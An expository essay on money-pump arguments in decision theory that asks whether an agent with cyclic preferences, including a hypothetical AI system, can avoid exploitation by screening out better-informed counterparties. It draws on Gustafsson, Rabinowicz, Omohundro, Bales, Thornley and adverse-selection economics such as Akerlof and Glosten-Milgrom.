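# Refusing to trade with better-informed counterparties as a defence against money pumps

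## What a money pump requires of the exploiter

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it is offered to what it holds, yet it ends up where it began with less money. The usual cause is a preference cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever it holds, it would pay to swap it for another. Philosophers use money pumps mainly to argue that such preferences are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that sufficiently capable AI systems won't have such preferences.

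An agent with a preference cycle might reply that a money pump needs an exploiter, meaning a counterparty (the other side of a trade) who profits from the structure of the agent's preferences and gives nothing of value in return. If the agent could recognise exploiters and refuse to trade with them, perhaps it could keep both its preferences and its money. It would be using counterparty screening, which means deciding whether to deal with a trader from evidence about who the trader is or how it behaves. Whether screening can work here depends first on what an exploiter needs to run the pump.

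### Three contracts and sixty dollars

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a money pump set in a dean's office in 1955. A professor has an offer of contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is then $1,000. The dean hints that each change of contract will cost her a $20 bribe.

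| Offer | She hands back | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | $20 |
| Second | C | B | $40 |
| Third | B | A | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. The dean has B and C again and can repeat the trades. Seventeen rounds would cost her $1,020, which is more than the difference in salary between A and C.

The professor pays at each step because twenty dollars is within the margin by which she prefers the next option. Gustafsson assumes that every preference has such a margin, perhaps a tiny one, so that a slightly worse version of the better thing is still preferred. Without this assumption, she could escape the pump by never paying for anything. The exploiter doesn't need three payments, since in what Gustafsson calls the standard version of the pump, the first two swaps are free and only the last one costs the victim something.

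This professor's preferences don't fit expected utility theory, the usual formal account of rational choice. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values (utilities) that an agent puts on its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. On this account, a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the weighting with a coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, which gives expected winnings of £3. To fit the theory, the professor would have to give contract A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

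A Dutch book, the betting counterpart of a money pump, is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

### What the dean has to have

The dean knows about the cycle because "a little birdie" told him which contract she would rather have, but the pump can run without this knowledge. If he kept offering her one of the other two contracts at random for $20, she would refuse about half of his offers. The ones she accepted would still take her from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, because those are the only swaps she wants. A lap would take six offers on average instead of three. Knowing the cycle makes the pump faster and gives the dean a reason to run it, but a patient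 trader who charges for every swap and doesn't care which contract he is left with could take all her money by accident.

The exploiter also has to know roughly how much the victim will pay at each step. If a swap is worth $20 to her, she will refuse to pay $200 for it, and if he asks only $1, he earns less than he could. The most he can take in one cycle is the sum of what she would pay for each of the three swaps. Her preferences must also stay cyclic as she loses money, and a professor down to her last $20 may well stop caring about prestige. Gustafsson describes a pump that costs its victim over $1,000,000, but it depends on the assumption that adding the same small sum of money to every option leaves the cycle intact.

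Then there are the contracts themselves. The dean needs B and C in his possession and has to be willing to part with them for a while. Bales makes the same point with an AI system whose exploitable preferences concern some rare mineral: nobody without access to the mineral can take advantage of them. (Bales adds motive to the list, since plenty of people who could run a pump have no wish to.)

The order of the offers matters too. A professor who holds A won't pay for B, so the dean has to begin with C. He must also avoid offering her everything at once. If he offers A for free, A for $20, B and C together, her preferences don't settle which of the three contracts she takes, since she prefers another contract to each of them. But under the choice rule that Gustafsson proposes for such cases, she would never pay $20 for A, because she prefers free A to that option and to everything that option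 beats. The dean can sell her A for $20 only after free A is no longer available to her.

Last, she has to keep dealing with the dean. If she stops after the first trade, she has paid $20 for C, which she wanted more than A, and the dean has made an ordinary sale. If she stops after the second, she is $40 down and holds B, which she ranks below A, the contract she started with. The dean's gain becomes pure profit only with the third trade. An exploiter whose victim may leave halfway risks his own goods, and Gustafsson sets aside one proposed pump for this reason, since its victim might end up with something better than they started with.

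### Which defence removes what

| The exploiter needs | Hiding one's preferences | Detecting the exploiter | Refusing all further offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the cycle | Removes it for a time | No effect | No effect |
| Knowledge of the margins | Removes it for a time | No effect | No effect |
| Possession of the goods | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Control over the order of offers | No effect | Removes it from that trader | Removes it from everyone |
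| A victim who keeps dealing | No effect | Removes it from that trader | Removes it from everyone |

Hiding one's preferences gives only limited protection against a money pump. The dean can offer the professor contracts at random and still get his $60, and he learns something about her ranking from each answer she gives.

Detecting the scheme ends the professor's dealings with this dean, but leaves her just as exploitable by another dean with the same three contracts. If she catches on at the third offer, when she holds B and is $40 down, walking out leaves her with a contract she ranks below A. By her own ranking, she does better to pay the last $20, take A back and then leave. Only walking out after the first trade leaves her with something she prefers to her original contract, and at that point she has very little evidence that anything is wrong. Late detection can still cap her loss,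 at $120 if she catches on after two laps.

Refusing all further offers is the surest of these defences and needs no detection. It is also the most expensive, because it shuts out honest traders. A dean who merely needed an assistant professor would have let her have C, and she would have been glad of it. Gustafsson has a further complaint about people who save themselves by resolving in advance to refuse. When the offer comes, they prefer what is on the table to what they hold, and on his view it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. Screening is on somewhat better ground here, because an agent that screens refuses on the strength of a belief about the trader, namely that accepting this offer will bring on others that leave it worse off. (Gustafsson has an answer to foresight of this kind too, a pump that takes its payment at the first step.)

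### Omohundro's argument and its proviso

The prediction about AI goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function. He gave the reasoning briefly in a 2008 conference talk, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

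Omohundro argues that an agent is open to exploitation if it doesn't behave as if it were maximising expected utility. By exploitation he means losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Other agents gain by finding such weaknesses, so they look for them and take the agent's money through what he calls "Dutch bets". In a market, this pushes agents towards rational behaviour. Natural selection does something similar among species, where a competitor can live off another's irrational behaviour until selection removes it. But both pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, so a weakness that nobody has found can last indefinitely. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would be different because it could inspect its own structure and consider every possible vulnerability, including those that no one has yet used. It would then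 have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, separates two often conflated claims: that rational agents must satisfy some axiom about preferences, and that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The resources needed to satisfy the axiom bear only on the second claim, where they are decisive, because a system has no reason to use more resources removing a weakness than it would ever lose by keeping it. Omohundro accepts that full rationality takes resources. A slide in *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), from his company Self-Aware Systems, reads "Full rationality is too expensive."

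Repairing her preferences takes computing time, and it also requires the professor to give up one of the three that form her cycle. Say she trains herself to prefer A to C. Her later self will then pay to get A in place of C, which leaves her worse off by her present preferences. Bales raises this problem for an AI that designs its own successor, and adds that effort spent on making preferences consistent can't go to other things, such as learning to reason better about finance.

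Screening is an alternative to repairing a preference cycle. A repair is worth only the loss it prevents, so it is worth less if the agent already has a cheaper way to prevent most of that loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every hundred of the professor's counterparties is a dean who would take $60 from her, and the other ninety-nine are honest traders, each worth $5 to her. Without any defence she loses $60 per hundred counterparties, and she should pay up to that amount for a repair. Now suppose she screens them, catching three in four exploiters and wrongly turning away one in fifty honest traders. Per hundred counterparties, she then loses an average of $15 to exploiters and about $10 in honest trade. If screening is free, a repair is now worth at most about $25 to her.

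Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, made a similar objection to Omohundro's argument without the arithmetic. They observed that nobody's preferences are fully consistent and that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but that people don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that could likewise keep its losses small would be under only weak pressure to become fully rational. Omohundro's argument therefore depends on the assumption that the advantages of being less exploitable outweigh the disadvantages of becoming an expected utility maximiser. They thought this most plausible in a highly competitive environment, where somebody is likely to try to exploit the AI.

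Company boards give the objection some support. In Bales's example, a board of three votes by majority. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, yet the board's preferences form a cycle. Many company boards keep voting this way despite fierce competition. Bales infers that either the exploitability does little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. He calls the argument "handwavey", which seems fair. Nobody in the example has tried to pump the board. To do so, an outsider would have to own X, Y and Z and get his proposals onto the agenda in the right order, and these difficulties may protect the board more than any vigilance of its own.

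Screening has another advantage over repair. Bales points out that fraudsters and better-informed investors can take money even from an agent with coherent preferences, so an agent that repairs its cyclic preferences still needs some way to judge whom it deals with. It may have to screen counterparties anyway, in which case protecting itself against money pumps takes little extra effort.

Some losses from circular preferences involve no exploiter, so there is nobody to refuse to trade with. Omohundro's example is a traveller who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. The traveller keeps moving between the cities, using up time and energy. Bales grants that such losses justify repairing some circular preferences, but only those that ordinary events are likely to set off.

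An agent pays for a repair once, but screening costs it money with every counterparty, if only through its mistakes. At the invented rates above, a professor who negotiates with a hundred people in her life loses about $25 by relying on screening. A trading program that meets a million counterparties loses about $250,000, enough to pay for a great deal of repair.

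## Why philosophers deny the exploiter any private knowledge

Philosophers who use money pumps as arguments about rationality care little how often anyone meets an exploiter, but they care a great deal about what he knows, because people with nothing wrong with their preferences often lose money to better-informed opponents. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz concluded that a money pump can count against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows at least as much as the exploiter, including any plan he has. The condition also appears in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) and in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

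The dean has private knowledge because he knows from the start that three offers are coming, while the professor learns of each one only when the dean makes it. An exploiter without private knowledge would behave more like Mr Whippee, the ice-cream seller in Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014). Mr Whippee announces every trade before the first, explains to his customer Jones why she will want each one, and lets her name the fee. He may even be a kindly old man who only wants people to have the flavour they like. If they repeat the cycle of trades often enough, Jones still loses all her money by acting on her preferences.

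The equal-knowledge condition, under which the exploiter knows nothing the agent doesn't, is awkward for a defence based on screening. An agent screens traders to find out whether they are running a pump, but under this condition she already knows. If the pump still works, better detection would not stop it.

### What foresight buys

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who sees where the trades are leading can stop the pump by turning one down.

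Backward induction, which means predicting one's last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier choices, makes the objection precise. In the standard pump, the dean offers the professor C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus $20, and any refusal ends the dealings. If she reached the last offer, she would pay, since she prefers A minus $20 to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A minus $20, while refusing it would leave her with C, which she prefers. So if she takes C at the first offer, she will keep it, and she prefers C to A. She accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with C, the $6,000 contract, without paying anything.

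Rabinowicz shows that this holds for any pump in which a refusal ends the dealings, regardless of how many options the cycle contains or how many laps the exploiter has planned. An agent who reasons this way never ends up with something she ranks below what she started with, because she correctly predicts where the first trade will lead and makes it only if she prefers that result to what she has. For some years this seemed to defeat the money pump, as Rabinowicz himself had argued in 1995.

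### When a refusal doesn't end the dealings

In 1997 he found a pump that works even on someone with foresight, as long as the exploiter is persistent. The dean announces that he will make exactly three offers, each depending on what the professor is holding. He will offer her C if she holds A, B if she holds C, and A for an extra $20 if she holds B. If she refuses an offer, he makes it again.

She will accept the third offer whatever it is, because she will prefer it to what she holds and no offer follows. Now suppose she holds C at the second offer. Accepting leads to B and then to A minus $20, while refusing leads to B. She prefers A minus $20, so she accepts. If she holds A instead, accepting leads to C and then B, while refusing leads only to C, so she also accepts. At the first offer, therefore, accepting leads to A minus $20 and refusing leads to B, so she accepts this offer and the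 two after it. Refusing would only leave her one step further back on the cycle, and she always prefers the next step.

The weak point in this reasoning is that she has to predict she would choose sensibly after a refusal that the same reasoning counts as a mistake. Having made one mistake, she may have no reason to trust herself to avoid another. Gustafsson gives an example of expectations under which she doesn't. Suppose she expects that she would blunder and finish with C if she accepted the first offer, but would finish with B if she refused it. Refusing is then the right move and accepting the mistake, so she expects to blunder only after a mistake. These expectations are consistent, and they save her $20. Rabinowicz had thought his pump was too short for this worry to matter, but Dougherty points out that one refusal already gives the agent some evidence against trusting herself, which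 may be enough for some agents.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending them once the professor accepts one. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The professor holds A, and the dean first offers to let her keep it for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A.

At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus $20 and B. She chooses A minus $20, so she pays the dean $20 for A, the contract she already had.

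This time the argument assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay. Then she would still trust herself when she faced the second offer, B. If it were rational to refuse that too, she would go on to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and she would take it. Refusing to pay would therefore get her B when she could have had A minus $20, which she prefers. So refusing to pay isn't rational either.

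The million-dollar pump is a longer version of the same scheme. The dean threatens to make 100,000,002 offers, going through the cycle repeatedly, with each offer a cent cheaper than the one before. The first is A for $1,000,000.02, and the last three are A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. The professor accepts the first offer, so the dean never has to make the others or part with B or C.

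The professor might well take the demand for $20 as proof that the dean is a crook and refuse to pay. But the dean would still offer her B for A, and she would accept because she knows that otherwise she would take C. She would end up as an associate professor, having rejected an outcome she ranks higher.

### An exit before the first offer

The professor cannot permanently stop dealing with the dean in any of these pumps. Suppose the Upfront pump is changed so that she can leave for good and keep A before he makes his first offer. (This extension isn't Gustafsson's, though it uses only his method.) She knows that she will end up with A minus $20 if she stays, so she leaves.

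Leaving may cost her some amount *k*, while staying would lead her to pay *p*. She then compares A minus *k* with A minus *p*. These differ only in money, so she leaves if *k* is smaller than *p* and stays and pays if it is larger. Her preference cycle doesn't affect this choice, because both options include A. In the million-dollar version, she would accept almost any cost of leaving.

It also matters how long the exit stays open. If leaving is free, backward induction gives these final holdings:

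| Pump | No exit | Exit before the first offer only | Exit before every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | C | C | C |
| Repeated offers | A minus $20 | A | C |
| Upfront | A minus $20 | A | A |

The first column of results comes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, and the other two follow by the same reasoning. If the professor can leave before every offer, a persistent dean does no better than one who gives up at the first refusal. She takes C and leaves, because staying would leave her with A minus $20. But if she could leave only before the last offer, that option would not help her in either of the pumps that work against agents with foresight, because by then she wants what the dean is about to offer.

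Gustafsson replies to added options of this sort, although he is addressing agents who revise their preferences or bind themselves to a plan, and he doesn't discuss leaving. He argues that an extra option creates a new decision problem, so what the agent does there is irrelevant to the original. If the option must be included, he can attach a cost to it that is high enough that the agent won't take it and so faces the original pump again. In the terms above, this means setting *k* higher than *p*.

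Both parts of the reply seem to carry over to leaving. Rabinowicz rejects the first part for an agent who sticks to a plan by refusing one offer after another, because each refusal is a new decision that the original problem already allowed. He grants that the first part would hold if choosing the plan were a single decision that settled everything, and leaving for good is a decision of that kind. Gustafsson can set the cost of leaving at whatever he likes because he is designing a thought experiment. Outside a thought experiment, someone has to be able to charge it. A market trader, for example, can't charge people for walking past his stall. The dean is closer to being able to, since a professor who walks out on him still has to work in his university.

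Leaving also has to be final. If the exploiter can find her again, perhaps by using another name, then leaving was just one more refusal, and she again faces the money pump with repeated offers.

Philosophers had the same dispute over Dutch books in which the bookmaker offers bets at different times. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher held that an agent could escape them by declining the early bets. Brian Skyrms asked why the bookmaker should give up if she did. Rabinowicz sides with Skyrms and gives an example. An agent thinks there is one chance in five that tomorrow she will give some hypothesis a probability of 1/2 when she should give it 3/4. If that happens, the bookmaker will offer her $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if the hypothesis is true, and she will think the price fair. She now values that promise at $15, so she expects to lose $5 on it, or $1 after allowing for the four chances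 in five that he never makes the offer. Declining bets today won't prevent this. But today he also offers her two bets that together turn the expected loss of $1 into a certain one, with a small bonus for taking each. She takes them for the bonuses, knowing that she will lose money overall.

### Refusing without leaving

An agent with no exit might still resolve to refuse everything the dean offers, and then do so. The decision theorist Edward McClennen defends this policy as resolute choice. In the Upfront pump, the professor refuses three times and keeps A without paying. An agent who decides that a trader is an exploiter and refuses him from then on is doing much the same thing, so Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice also apply to much screening.

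Refusing becomes hard to justify at the last offer, when the dean offers C for A and nothing will follow. Before this, the professor could refuse because accepting, or even staying, would lead to something worse. Now that reason is gone, and she would be refusing a trade she'd gladly make with an honest dean, on the same terms and with the same result.

Gustafsson considers how a resolute agent might explain refusing the last offer. She might say that her plan leaves her better off than if she had never made one. That was a reason to adopt the plan, but at the last offer she is choosing between A and C, and she prefers C. She might instead have changed her preferences when she made the plan, so that she now ranks A first. That stops the pump, but only because she has given up her cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show she should do. Or the plan might have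 made her unable to accept, though Gustafsson doubts that anyone loses the ability to break a plan by making it.

Many people would say more simply that they hate being swindled and would rather keep B than buy back A from a swindler. Gustafsson treats this as a mistake about sunk costs. By the last offer of the standard pump, the chance to keep A for free has gone, and he sees no reason why that lost chance should affect a choice between B and A minus $20. In the Upfront pump, the professor hasn't yet lost anything when the dean asks for money. But she can predict that she won't keep A if she refuses, so Gustafsson thinks she should already regard the free A as lost.

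This argument is less convincing when the agent has a reputation to protect. Someone known never to pay swindlers will probably meet fewer of them, and she can still gain that benefit by refusing the last offer. But this isn't really a counterexample, because refusing now gets her something she wants. She is no longer choosing between A and C alone, so the dean would need a different pump.

### A test of rationality or a practical danger

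Gustafsson's argument doesn't require money pumps to be likely. He assumes that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational even when that situation never arises. Whether people are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. If the money pump is a test of this kind, refusing to trade with exploiters is no defence, because an agent who refuses still has preferences that would cost her money if she couldn't refuse.

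David Lewis took the same attitude to Dutch books. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes him as granting that "sneaky Dutchmen" are rare and adding that "if ever you see one coming, you can refuse to do business with him". He thought the real fault is that an agent open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky.

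Dougherty strengthens the test with a pump that doesn't use backward induction. Jones starts with one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. Mr Whippee offers her strawberry in exchange for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Whatever she does about the other two trades, she prefers to accept the first, because she would rather have a pint of strawberry than a pint of vanilla and the fee. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third trades, so she accepts all three and ends up with one pint of each flavour again, minus the fee.

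Dougherty admits two limits. The pump fails against someone whose preferences form a cycle over single pints but become consistent when she holds two or more. It also fails if one choice influences another. Suppose that refusing the first trade would cause Jones to refuse the rest. Then she should compare accepting every trade with refusing every trade, and she would refuse them all. A permanent exit links her choices in this way, so the deluxe pump also depends on the customer not leaving for good.

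In a 2013 paper that Levy discusses, Gustafsson did without the exploiter and gave the agent a single choice among A, B and C. Whichever she picks, she prefers one of the others. Levy replies that preferences between pairs of options needn't determine what someone wants when all three are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would look cowardly when the alternative was the mountains. Offered all three, he can go happily to Rome. Levy concludes that neither the money pump nor Gustafsson's argument shows cyclic preferences to be irrational.

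Rabinowicz reaches a similar verdict by thinking about a married couple. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z third, while her husband would rather have Z than Y. A trader can swap X for Y with the wife, Y for Z with the husband and Z for X with the wife, charging a little for each swap. Both spouses have consistent preferences, and both can see what is going on. They lose money because neither controls what the other does with their joint property. Rabinowicz thinks that a single agent stands in much the same relation to her later self, so being open to a pump over time doesn't by itself show that she is irrational. (In their joint paper he and Gustafsson leave the question open.)

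Someone who only wants to keep her money can ignore this dispute. Her exploiters won't announce their plans, and screening may help her because it recovers some of the knowledge that the philosophers' condition would have given her. But if she still loses money, the loss doesn't show that her preferences are irrational, since her ignorance may explain it. Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems* about artificial agents that don't know which trades are coming.

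His main concern there is incomplete preferences. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album without being indifferent, since adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make it prefer the egg. It might then swap the egg for the album and later swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley suggests that the agent should never choose anything it ranks below something it has already turned down. The agent has to remember its own refusals, but it needn't form any opinion of the trader. Thornley argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent uses backward induction, knows in advance what trades it will meet, and has transitive strict preferences, so that whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z it also prefers X to Z. The argument doesn't cover the professor, whose strict preferences aren't transitive.

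A commenter on Thornley's essay objected to the assumption that the agent knows in advance what offers are coming, comparing it to the claim that you can always win at chess if you know your opponent's moves. Real agents lack that knowledge, and without it the rule can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit them. For example, an agent that has turned down two things may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them. The commenter therefore blamed the losses on the agent's ignorance and its preferences together.

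The professor's case supports this. If she had a consistent ranking, with A above B and B above C, she wouldn't need to know the dean's plans. She would refuse C at once, and no series of swaps that she regards as improvements could bring her back to A with less money. If she kept her cyclic preferences but learned his plans, she would escape the standard pump but not the Upfront one. So a loss to a better-informed exploiter neither proves nor rules out that her preferences are irrational.

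These arguments don't settle how AI systems will behave. Harris, summarising Bales's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three claims that would together make their behaviour predictable: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what such an agent will do. Bales argues that all three are false. Screening out better-informed counterparties gives some reason to doubt the second, because a system that could reliably walk away from exploiters might keep its cyclic preferences without losing money.

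The dean may also know something about the contracts themselves, for example, that the university is about to cut full professors' pay. A professor with consistent preferences will then overpay for contract A as readily as one with cyclic preferences, unless she can infer something from the dean's eagerness to sell it.

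## What a single offer reveals about the trader who makes it

A dean who knows that full professors are about to lose pay is an informed trader, a counterparty who knows more than the agent about what the traded good is worth. Informed traders sell what they know is overpriced and buy what they know is underpriced, so offers tend to come from those who gain most at the recipient's expense. Economists call this adverse selection. Their work on it leads to a simple rule for deciding when to refuse a stranger, and part of that rule also applies to exploiters.

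### Used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why the used cars on sale are worse on average than the cars on the road. An owner learns whether his car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, so he keeps it.

In Akerlof's numerical example, nothing sells at all. Car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so if both could see the quality, every car could change hands at a profit to both. But buyers see only the price. The average car on the road is worth 1.5 to a buyer, so a price of 1.2 looks like a bargain. At that price, though, only owners of cars below 1.2 will sell. Their cars have an average quality of 0.6, which makes them worth 0.9 to a buyer. A lower price doesn't help, because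 at any price *p* up to 2 the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. (The takeover game, a laboratory experiment, has much the same structure.)

The buyer's mistake at 1.2 is to value the car before asking why its owner would accept that price. Who starts the dealings can matter too. Akerlof quotes two examples of counterparty screening. One is from an insurance textbook, according to which companies look twice at people who seek health insurance when no agent has approached them. The other is from a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village, who gave credit to anyone who anchored there regularly but thought twice about people he didn't know well.

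Screening also prevents some honest trades, a harm that Akerlof found in dishonesty too. Dishonest sellers harm the people they cheat, but they also drive out honest business because wary buyers avoid all sellers.

### The dealer's two prices

A dealer on a stock exchange can't make enquiries about each customer, but he can choose his prices. The gap between his buying and selling prices is the bid-ask spread. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*, showed that adverse selection alone can produce a spread, even when the dealer has no costs and competition leaves him no profit. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, explain that dealers recover from uninformed traders what they lose to informed ones, and trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Bagehot.

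A simplified version of Glosten and Milgrom's example gives the size of the spread. A good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A share *m* of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 0. The rest buy or sell at random, perhaps because they have savings to invest or need cash. The dealer knows *m* but can't tell which traders are informed. Here *m* is the base rate, the share of all counterparties who are exploiters or informed traders, before the dealer has any evidence about a particular one.

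Suppose the next customer wants to buy. If the good is worth 100, all the informed traders and half of the uninformed ones would buy, so the chance of a purchase is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If it is worth 0, only half of the uninformed traders would buy, so the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. Since these two chances add up to 1 and the two values were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the good is worth 100, given that the customer wants to buy, is (1 + *m*)/2. Its expected value is then 50(1 + *m*), the lowest price at which the dealer can sell without expecting a loss. By the same reasoning, if the customer wants to sell, the most the dealer can pay without expecting a loss is 50(1 − *m*).

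If one trader in five is informed, a dealer sells at 60 and buys at 40. Over a hundred separate sales at 60, he loses 40 to each of twenty informed buyers, or 800 in all. The other eighty buyers pay 60 for something worth 50 on average, so he makes 800 from them, which offsets the loss.

The dealer's selling price is his estimate of the good's value after someone buys it. Glosten and Milgrom call this a condition of no regret, because a customer's decision to buy is bad news for the dealer, but he has already allowed for it in the price. After one purchase at 60, he raises his selling price to about 69 and his buying price to 50. As trade continues, his estimate approaches the true value and the informed traders lose their advantage. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, doubling a small share of informed traders roughly doubles the spread, but prices then reflect nearly all of what those traders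 know after only about a quarter as many trades.

Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, show that the size of an order also changes what others believe the good is worth. If there are too many informed traders and the uninformed ones can stay away, there may be no price at which the dealer breaks even.

The same arithmetic can explain why a sensible person might refuse both sides of a bet. Suppose she thinks an event has an even chance, and a stranger offers to sell her a ticket that pays 100 if it happens. She refuses to buy it for 45, and when he offers to buy such a ticket from her for 55, she refuses that too. If she thinks that one in five of the people who propose such bets know the outcome, she should pay no more than 40 for the ticket and sell it for no less than 60. She has a definite opinion about the event and refuses because of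 what the stranger might know, though she may seem to have no settled opinion or to dislike uncertain odds. This reason for caution depends on the stranger choosing which side to take. If he had to name one price and let her choose whether to buy or sell, he could no longer count on getting the winning side.

This kind of caution can protect a buyer from a Dutch book, such as the pair of rain tickets at 60 cents each, even if she never suspects one. If she won't pay more than 50 cents for either ticket because she fears the seller is better informed, the pair costs her at most the dollar she is sure to collect.

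### When to accept one offer

Someone who can't change the price can only take an offer or leave it. Suppose that she gains *g* from an honest trade and loses *L* to an informed trader, while refusing costs her nothing. Let *q* be the probability that this counterparty is informed, given that he has made this offer. Accepting gains her (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average, so she should accept only if

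*q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 20, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If one in twenty such offers (5%) comes from an informed trader, she should refuse them all, even though the other nineteen would have benefited her.

The dealer's selling price follows from the same rule. At 60 he gains 10 on average from an uninformed buyer and loses 40 to an informed one, so his limit is 10/50, or 20%, which is the share of informed traders. He adjusts his price until the limit equals that share, whereas her limit is already fixed by the offer, and she has to compare it with the share of informed traders she faces.

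*q* is the share of offers that come from informed traders, which can be higher than the base rate of informed traders. Suppose that only 2% of traders are informed, well under the limit of 4.8%, but each makes five times as many offers as an honest trader. Then for every 98 honest offers there are 10 from informed traders, and *q* is about 9.3%. She could safely trade with someone she picked at random, but not with someone who approached her. Insurers make the same distinction when they check unprompted applicants more carefully.

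### Why rational traders might never bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information gives people no reason to trade at all. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Traders maximise expected utility and are either neutral or averse to risk.
- Before the private information arrives, the goods are already where they should be, in the sense that no trade could make one person better off without making another worse off.
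- Traders may disagree about how likely various states of the world are, but they agree on how likely each piece of news would be in each state.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it. Everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

If it is common knowledge that all the traders find some trade at least as good as not trading, they must all be indifferent between the two. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

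The proof recasts the trade as an earlier agreement. Suppose that after the news arrives, it is common knowledge that some trade is acceptable to everyone and makes at least one person strictly better off. Then the traders could have agreed beforehand to make this trade whenever this situation arose, and otherwise to do nothing. That agreement would have improved on the original allocation, which contradicts the assumption that no improvement was possible.

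When nobody needs cash or insurance, the only reason to propose a trade is the hope of an advantageous bet. If the other side accepts, that is evidence that the bet isn't advantageous. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two bettors, here called Ann and Ben, consider betting a dollar. There are five possible situations, and neither bettor can tell all of them apart.

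| Situation | Chance that it arises and Ann wins | Chance that it arises and Ben wins | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose they are in situation 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which gives her two chances in three of winning. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which also gives him two chances in three. If each considers only their own information, they both accept.

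But Ann can consider when Ben would accept. In situation 5 she would know it was 5 and refuse, since she would lose four times in five. So if Ben knew it was 4 or 5 and Ann accepted, he could infer that it was 4, where she wins three times in four, and he would refuse. Therefore, if Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and Ben accepts, it must be 3, where the bet is even. Ben can reach the same conclusion from his side. Both now know that the bet has no expected gain, so they turn it down if they dislike risk even slightly.

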